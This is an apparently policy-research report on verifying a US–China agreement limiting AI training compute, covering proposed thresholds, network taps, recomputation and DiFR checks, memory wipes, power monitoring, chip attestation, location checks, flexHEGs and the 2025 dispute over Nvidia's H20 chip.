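*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits on training. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other three, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column below gives the number of chips that could reach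 each ban's threshold in 30 days, at the same speed as in the example above.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Chips that reach the ban in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1 million |

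The bans' limits differ by a factor of 1,000, so a trial could not assume any particular number. The choice of limit also affects which verification methods matter. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the strictest limit within a month and still be well below the size that satellites reliably detect, so verifying that limit would depend heavily on declarations and inspections.

Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. Developers would need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would be present. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them. Countries would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, into declared facilities.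 Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations at their full rated speed; at 40% of that speed, the run would take about 18 days. They call their thresholds best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

An agreement could set a threshold without banning training runs above it. Daley considers one in which the two countries could continue large training runs if they declared them in advance and let each other monitor them. Each would gain some warning of what the other was doing. This would require less of both governments than a ban, though a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give warning.

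All these limits use computing as a stand-in for what a model can do, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an instrument accurate to a factor of 1.3, as the Reagan administration claimed CORRTEX was, would be off by about as much as algorithms improve in three months. Small errors in measuring computing should therefore matter less than small errors in measuring yield did in 1988, and undeclared or mislabelled work is the greater danger.

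### Four claims a trial could test

The first three claims below come from Amodo's examples, and the fourth comes from the chip register in the draft treaty. Amodo does not treat its list as final and asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them.

**(a) These chips run inference and do not train.** Scher and colleagues define training as any process that optimises a model's weights, so even a brief adjustment to an existing model would make the claim false unless the parties agreed to allow a certain amount of training. The claim would still hold if the chips produced text that was used to train a model elsewhere. Checking the claim might reveal how many customers the operator has and how efficiently it serves them.

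The claim would support a halt to large training runs that leaves existing models in use, as *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes. Scher and Thiergart see this kind of halt as a substitute for banning dangerous AI directly, which they think nobody yet knows enough to do. The substitute may be getting weaker, because the developers' statement of July 2026 was about AI that automates AI research, and much of that work is inference, which the halt would still allow.

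**(b) The model served is the declared one.** The claim is false if the operator answers any request with another model, or with a version of the declared model that has been trained further, perhaps to remove its safeguards. The secrets at risk are the weights and the users' prompts. Verifying this claim would help enforce a rule that developers must test a model before releasing it widely, for example to see whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. It would not show whether the tests were good. It could also help enforce a rule about which models may do AI research.

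**(c) A training run used the declared code, data and amount of computing.** Extra data, altered code or additional training steps would make this claim false. The declaration would also have to cover the starting weights, because otherwise a developer could begin with a model that had already taken 10^24 operations to train and declare only the last 10^21.

This claim probably involves the most valuable secrets, because the code and data reveal a developer's methods. Scher and colleagues would require developers to report all their code and data before a monitored run, but inspectors could not take any data away. The claim could also support milder rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests limits on model size, minimum scores on safety tests, or just an agreement to publish test results.

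**(d) A declared cluster holds the declared number of chips.** This would be false if chips were missing, added or swapped for a different type. Missing chips matter because the owner might have moved them to a secret site. A check could reveal the location, capacity and wiring of a country's computing. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. The claim doesn't cover what the chips are doing, but many rules could use it. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry of chip locations.

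All four claims concern chips that a country has declared, so verifying them would not reveal a hidden data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined state might conceal one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. CORRTEX likewise measured only declared tests, a weakness that seismometers made up for in 1988.

### Whether a trial can come before a rule

A sceptic could object that testing a method makes no sense before there is a rule to check. Engineers would not know which claim to test or how accurate the method must be. Some tools work for only one claim, as Amodo acknowledges, so engineers might spend years on an instrument that no treaty needs. An early trial could also give opponents of an agreement a list of flaws to use against it.

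The 1988 trial cleared the way for ratifying a treaty that already contained a numerical limit, which both countries said they were observing. The episode shows that a trial can get a stalled limit ratified, but it is weak evidence that a trial can create a limit where none exists.

Daley offers a better precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Two decades would be far too long for AI, and the group worked within established arms-control institutions, but it began its work before there was a treaty.

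Waiting is also risky, because negotiators who lack an accepted verification method may leave out the activity they most need to limit. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

The objection is strongest for claims tied to one particular rule. It is weaker for counting chips, which most of the proposed agreements would require, and for measuring the computation used in a declared run, which could support either a ban or a system of warnings. Engineers could measure the error rates and leaks of both methods now, and governments could decide later how much error and leakage to accept.

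## Measuring from outside the chip: network taps, recomputation and power

Counting chips is mostly a job for inspectors, but the other three claims depend on what the chips have computed. A chip can report on its own work through attestation, but the inspecting side must then trust a processor that the host may have altered. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives both examples in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and concludes that verification should not depend on a chip that both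 sides trust. The alternative is to treat the AI chips as suspect and measure the traffic on their cables, the contents of their memory and the power they draw.

### The main scheme

Cankaya's paper is a working draft that invites corrections, but it describes the whole process from cable to verdict:

1. The two sides isolate a group of AI chips so that data can enter and leave only through a few known cables. Guards and sensors watch for other routes, such as radio signals.
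2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic. On optical fibre, the simplest tap is a splitter, which consists of two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light enters each.
3. The tap computes a hash of each stretch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. The host stores the traffic itself.
4. The inspecting side later picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching traffic to a sealed room in its own data centre, and declare what work the traffic came from.
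5. Computers in the room repeat the declared work, for example by running the declared model on the same prompt. They compare the result with the recorded one, and only a brief verdict leaves the room.

A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from any amount of data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the hash or to find other data with the same hash. The inspecting side can therefore hold a hash of the host's data without being able to read the data, and the host cannot later substitute less incriminating data. The host fails the check if it does not produce data that matches the hash.

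The inspecting side supplies the tap, so the host has reason to distrust it. A second splitter, on the cable that carries the hashes away, gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the tap is sending nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to cheating by the host. Network messages contain some arbitrary numbers, such as session identifiers, in which the host could hide information. The device it describes overwrites these with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

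The sealed room is harder to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computers for repeating the work "a tall order", because both sides must believe that the machines give correct answers and leak nothing. Cankaya proposes at least three separate clusters: one that the host trusts, one that the inspecting side trusts and one from a third party. All receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. Each side can even run the heavy calculations on AI chips it does not trust, provided it keeps the host's declared answer from those chips, because a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match without that answer.

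Taps are cheapest on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, which carry prompts, answers and instructions. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. The cables between chips carry far more traffic. Taps there would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, and would probably have to sample the traffic rather than record all of it. Taps on the external cables suit inference, where a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained group. Training may involve every chip in a cluster, so the inspecting side would have to isolate the whole cluster or tap its internal cables.

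The basic equipment for network taps already exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. Engineers have not yet shown that two hostile parties can rely on the same tap. Cankaya and colleagues have not validated their device in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They cite other researchers' equipment that cleans traffic at the higher speed, so the gap looks like an engineering problem.

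Taps at the edge of a data centre make it difficult to get the results of hidden work out unnoticed, but they do not stop the work inside.

### How many checks are enough

Repeating all of a data centre's work would take a second data centre. Random checks are far cheaper. Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false and the inspecting side checks n of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

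1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the recorded work is not what the host declared, 300 checks will find some of it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so checking a large site need not take more computing than checking a small one. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers 3,200 requests of typical length to a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Repeating them would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, roughly 3% of the computing in the ten-hour training run described earlier. A few dozen ordinary server processors could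 do it in a day.

The formula assumes that the host fixed its records before it knew which ones the inspecting side would choose, that the records cover all the work, and that a check never misses a false record. If a check catches a false record only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Even a perfect check works well only against repeated cheating. If the host hides one forbidden job among a million honest records, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. A training run has many steps, so it should leave more than one false record, but a single misuse of a dangerous model might leave only one.

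The same arithmetic can hurt an honest host. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 300 checks of honest work have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Under a treaty, a false alarm could lead to a false accusation, so a check needs a very low false-alarm rate or a second, stricter test for suspicious results.

### Why identical runs give different answers

Recomputation is complicated because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

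An AI chip divides long sums among many small circuits. The order of the additions affects how the result is rounded, and that order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens a language model picks. Because the model writes one token at a time, that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although the software was always supposed to pick the highest-scoring token.

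DiFR, short for Divergence From Reference, is a way to tell differences caused by rounding from those with other causes. A model gives every possible next token a score. To vary the answers, the software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the inspecting side knows the seed, it can generate the same numbers, and an honest host's choice of token should differ from the inspecting side's only because of rounding.

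The inspecting side feeds the prompt and the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and computes for each token:

divergence = highest total on the trusted machine − total for the host's token

If both machines chose the same token, the divergence is zero. If the trusted machine gives "large" a total of 7.31 and "big" a total of 7.30, and the host's answer has "big", the divergence is only 0.01, which rounding could plausibly explain. A host token with a total of 4.3 would give a divergence of about 3, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The method caps extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

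### What the DiFR experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as a wrong seed, slightly too much randomness, or weights compressed from 16 bits to four, which a provider might do to save money.

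In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The experimenters scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and allowed false alarms in at most 1% of cases. The method scored above 0.999 for the compressed weights after 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. Compression of the model's working memory of the conversation was harder to detect, typically taking 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When host and inspector used the same type of chip and the same software, the method reliably found every fault within a few thousand tokens.

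Differences in equipment made detection harder. For the largest model, the experimenters pooled honest runs from A100s and H200s, and the standard method could no longer reliably detect the slight excess of randomness or one of the simulated software bugs. Other ways of combining the token scores restored good performance. Honest runs using one software package differed from the rest about as much as runs with a deliberate fault did, so the experimenters left that package out of the main comparison for that model. Two governments using DiFR would also have to decide which differences to accept.

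A second version of the method compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and needed only two tokens to detect the compressed weights. It also worked best on matching chips. To detect the compressed working memory almost perfectly in the largest model, the host had to record 0.375 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 30 bytes when the host used A100s. The fingerprints show only that the model could have processed a given text, which a dishonest host could have written by other means.

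These results are good evidence that a verifier can check whether a host is serving the model it declared. They are much weaker evidence that a verifier can detect secret training, which the experiments did not test. All the chips came from Nvidia, and an Nvidia chip may well differ more from a Huawei chip than from an Nvidia chip of another generation. Both versions of DiFR also need a copy of the weights, which for a secret model would have to stay in the sealed room.

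### Removing the tolerance

A method that tolerates small differences leaves the host some room to hide messages in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with checks of this kind, about a tenth of a bit per token could escape. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a large model's weights in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the host controls all the answers, but Cankaya and colleagues still consider the leak by far the largest gap left in their design.

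The solution may be to reproduce the rounding exactly. In his paper on bit-exact verification, Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the host records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. With all five held constant, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except in a few pieces of software where the order of additions depends on which circuit finishes first.

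Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it predicted the intermediate results of individual layers on four types of Nvidia chip without error, including 71 million values from one part of the calculation. If engineers could do the same for Huawei's chips, each country's inspectors could check the other's work without owning its hardware. The demonstration so far covers only inference on Nvidia chips. Training makes more use of the software whose results vary, although exact alternatives exist. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such alternatives for its V4 model and reports little loss of speed.

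### Memory wipes

A host secretly training a model would have to keep the weights somewhere between steps. A memory wipe is meant to leave no room for them. The inspecting side fills the machine's memory with random data that the host cannot compress, then requests the contents of random locations, with a short time limit for replies. If the machine returns the correct data in time, its memory must be full of the random data, and anything stored there before has been overwritten.

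Computer scientists first developed proofs of memory erasure for small, cheap devices that might carry malicious software. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical comparison of the existing methods and finds them feasible, although slow devices needed several seconds. AI servers have far more memory. Based on experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips, Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a server unit with the newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow to fill, or about 43 minutes without the disks.

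A successful wipe shows that the machine held nothing else at that moment, but not what it did an hour earlier. It also interrupts legitimate work. The host might cheat by fetching the answers from another computer. That takes one or two millionths of a second, about ten times as long as reading local memory, so a precise clock should detect it. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell two servers apart by this delay. It would be simpler to disconnect the machine from its neighbours during the wipe.

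### Power monitoring

Chips use more electricity when they work harder, so a power meter gives a rough measure of how much computing a site has done. Baker and colleagues would compare that estimate with the host's declarations. If the estimate is much higher than the amount of computing the host declared and the inspecting side verified, some computing is missing from the records.

Scher and Thiergart call the general approach "compute accounting". The host lists what its chips did, the inspecting side verifies as much of the list as it can, and the two work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation. The margin of error matters because unexplained time adds up. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If power readings left 5% of that time unexplained (an illustrative figure), the gap would be 360,000 chip-hours, about half of what a training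 run of 10^24 operations would take at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. Over two months, the unexplained time would be about enough for the host to reach the strictest of the proposed limits.

A meter also cannot show which model was running or whose data it used. Patterns in the readings might help to distinguish training from inference. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model classified work as training or inference from readings of power, temperature, memory, clock speed and how busy the chips were. A separate meter would measure only power, and a host could try to make one kind of work look like another. Power monitoring is therefore best at finding large discrepancies, which the inspecting side can investigate by other means.

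Baker and colleagues think that either network taps or power sensors could eventually be enough on their own, but that a determined state could get around both until engineers make substantial progress.

### The pilots so far

Amodo's H200 pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR, is the closest thing to a working version of the main scheme. Amodo is also working on hashing, power analysis and memory wipes, and has published timings for the wipes. Its description of the pilot includes no detection or error rates, which would be more useful than the laboratory results for DiFR because the pilot has to capture real traffic before it can check anything.

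Amodo's account of Lucid Computing's H100 testbed does not name the government that pays for the red team or report any findings. Lucid also offers researchers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California, on condition that they publish their work. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* says the site has one cabinet for testing power, network and physical checks, but no guaranteed AI chips. Engineers could learn there how to install a network tap in a commercial data centre, but not whether the tap could expose a hidden training run.

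The designers themselves acknowledge that hidden channels remain and that outside specialists still need to attack the complete system.

### Whether the two governments would accept these methods

Outside measurement has some political advantages over attestation. Both sides can examine a glass splitter under a microscope, and it works the same way on cables from Nvidia and Huawei servers. Neither government has to vouch for the other's chip factories. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

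The main drawback is that the equipment handles live traffic. Their preferred position for the tap is just after the data centre decrypts incoming messages, so customers' prompts would pass in readable form through hardware that a rival state had helped to design. The tap could instead hash the encrypted traffic, and the host would store the keys for later checks. The sealed room is even more sensitive because it would process weights and training data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits to the inspecting side could matter there.

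Physical access may be just as contentious. The scheme requires continuous monitoring of the cables and everyone who enters the building. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing access to the chips themselves.

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would allow such equipment on a working cluster. On the wider problem, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he did not know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, because China might not do the same. His doubt is a reason to want verification, but not an endorsement of foreign taps. American authorities do use taps at home, where about 100 telecommunications providers have one supplier's passive probes on their networks to comply with the law on police interception.

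China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so its companies are used to government supervision. But those rules give foreigners no access, and Baker and colleagues note that Beijing has retreated from stricter safety proposals for fear of falling behind. DeepSeek's software, which reproduces results exactly, would make Chinese models easier to check, but that was a company's technical choice, not evidence of government policy.

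Both governments would probably find a tap on an isolated test rack much easier to accept than one on a commercial or military cluster. The United States would likely worry most about exposing companies' model weights and customers' data. China, which has far fewer advanced chips, might worry more about revealing how it uses them.

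## Attestation by the chip itself, and checks on its location

Attestation is cheaper and less intrusive than network taps and recomputation, because the chip produces a report on itself that the inspecting side can check over an internet connection. But the inspecting side has to trust the company that made the chip.

### How remote attestation works

Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers who run sensitive work on rented machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the version on Nvidia's H100, which relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip. In general, the process has six steps:

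1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip. The key has a public counterpart, which anyone can use to check a signature but nobody can use to make one.
2. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a chip it made.
3. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
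4. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the measurement and the challenge together and returns them.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved firmware.

The challenge stops the host from replaying an old report. A valid reply is good evidence that a particular chip is switched on and that it started with approved firmware.

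Attestation is already useful for counting chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recount in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the scheme allegedly involved dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers, set out for inspectors to find. The dummies could not have signed a fresh challenge, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using attestation as confirmation.

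Attestation is less useful for finding out what the chips are doing. A hash of the firmware does not identify the model or the data, unless other trusted software measures those too. The approved software may also have flaws, as researchers repeatedly found in SGX, Intel's older system for isolating programs. In 2025 Nvidia's protected mode did not cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Attestation is also weaker against anyone with physical access to the chip, and the host always has that access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a hostile state substantial but narrowing.

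The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. A signed count of arithmetic operations could show how much computing a training run used. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so they would suit a demonstration between cooperating engineers better than a treaty.

### Location checks by signal delay

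Attestation can also provide a rough check on where a chip is. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within about 1,500 km. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

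The response time gives an upper bound on the chip's distance, but not its position. Indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the delay, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds might be 900 km away or next door on a slow connection. A host can also make a nearby chip look distant by delaying its reply, but it cannot make a distant chip reply sooner than physics allows.

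Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the circle around each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to estimate the most likely position from several delays. These estimates depend on assumptions about how directly the signals travelled, and a host could exploit those assumptions. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private lines could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that an adversary who took over a landmark server could falsify its timings. The check actually locates the secret key, so it also relies on the key never having left the chip.

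An upper bound on distance suits export controls. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. But an AI agreement would need evidence that a chip is in the declared building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which would not distinguish between two data centres in the same city. Even that accuracy would require a nearby landmark, because a signal in fibre covers 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond. In a joint trial, the visitors could bring their own landmark server rather than trust one controlled by the host.

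Location checks are further along than most AI verification methods. Engineers have built a basic prototype on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that adapting the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia now offers a commercial version in a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" outside the United States (neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines signal delays with data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). A joint trial would need only a tiny fraction of that many chips.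 But smugglers are a weaker opponent than a government, so commercial use is limited evidence that the method would work between rival states.

Officials can also check a chip's location without software. Avellar and Grunewald propose that American officials pick a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. The burden should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, in one American centre at a rate of about nine a year for every 2,000. The United States and China could adapt this idea for each other's declared chips, although each would have to hand over working hardware for a few days.

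### Chips that report on or enforce agreed rules

Ordinary attestation identifies a chip and its software. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would let a chip prove much more about the work it does, and perhaps refuse work that breaks a rule. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, set out an early version of the idea. ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a three-part study, published in 2025.

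The design has two main parts. The first is a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor the instructions and data passing in each direction. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign a summary. If it accounted for all of the chip's work, it could also support a negative claim, such as that the chip had done no training. The second part is a sealed enclosure around the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone opens it, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables itself.

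A flexHEG that only reports could reveal that the host had broken a rule, but could not prevent it. An enforcing version could require a licence that other governments renew, and slow or stop the chip when the licence expired. Some designs would require approval from several governments, so that no single government could switch off another's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which four include verification on the chip and four include kill switches.

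As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed flexHEGs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Time is a bigger obstacle than chip area. A related design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip the size of an H100 and use less than 1% of its area, but the paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to get them into wide use. Had the companies started that April, wide use would have come between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2025 that building flexHEGs directly into AI chips might take three to five years.

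A trial could begin before this hardware is widely used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the ARIA study, argues that even a few prototypes could allow useful exercises, such as testing a model in a way that lets other countries verify the results. IFP has recommended a publicly funded, open research programme to develop this kind of hardware. A prototype for a US–China trial should probably only report information and have no power to disable chips remotely, because China's internet regulator objected to that power in 2025.

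### The 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China in late 2023 to comply with US export controls. It had 15% to 30% of the H100's performance but accounted for 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China, according to 德正 (2025), a journalist at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

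On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden features that let a manufacturer control a device or collect its data. It recommended Chinese chips for people in key posts with access to secrets. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to a meeting about its H20 chip.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the Chinese regulator's explanation for summoning Nvidia. The regulator said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It did not name the experts or describe a specific flaw. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and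 submit supporting documents.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it could have led to a formal security review. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and published a longer reply in early August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a secret control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Nvidia also distinguished controls built permanently into a chip from optional software that the owner installs and manages.

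The denial did not satisfy Beijing. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily called for "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Another state outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national-security work. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had made it very clear to China that the H20 had no backdoor. By December, Beijing was reportedly considering an approval process that would require companies to explain why Chinese chips did not meet their needs, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking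 function for AI chips against smuggling*.

Beijing may have had motives besides security, since the warnings also helped Chinese chipmakers. But American politicians were openly asking for tracking, so the worry about it had some basis.

Both sides could cite later events in their support. When Nvidia's location software became public in December 2025, the company told Wccftech that neither it nor any remote actor could disable its chips. A year later, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具*, 2026) cautioned readers against thinking of Fleet Intelligence as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch. However, Nvidia had originally described location checks as opt-in (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*), and within a year it announced that they would be compulsory for some foreign customers. A Chinese official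 who believed everything Nvidia said in 2025 could still worry about what Washington might require of the company next.

### Who controls the root of trust

A signed report from an H20 could not have settled the argument, because its credibility would have depended on the manufacturer, which was itself under suspicion. The manufacturer creates the secret keys, issues the certificates and decides which firmware counts as approved. A dishonest manufacturer, or one forced to cooperate by its government, could certify altered firmware or issue valid keys for chips that do not exist.

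Chinese inspectors at an American data centre with Nvidia chips would therefore have to trust a company subject to American law. American inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei chips in China. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, American inspectors might well accept the chips' reports, but the Chinese host would fear that the chips were sending the Americans too much information.

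### Possible remedies

Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss several remedies in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the ARIA study. The most advanced is to use open designs. The open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for a chip's security circuitry, so Chinese and American engineers could examine the same plans. Aarne and Petrie think such projects could provide parts of a flexHEG, though most have limited resources.

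Even a published design may contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest a detailed international review in which the designers would have to justify every choice. The factory may also have departed from the published design.

Random inspection of finished chips is meant to detect sabotage at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors might test about one device in 1,000 and compare detailed images of its circuits with the design. If a factory had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 10 sabotaged devices, the chance would be about 1%, and they acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

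The odds of picking a sabotaged chip are better in a small trial, where the two sides can inspect a larger share. Suppose the host supplies 20 chips and the visitors choose 10 at random to take apart. If two of the 20 are sabotaged, the chance of choosing at least one is 76%. Finding the sabotage in that chip is harder because some changes, Cankaya warns, are nearly invisible even under an electron microscope. Joint inspection of this kind is still only a proposal for AI chips. China could start on its own with the H200s it is allowed to buy, but American engineers would need a supply of Huawei's chips.

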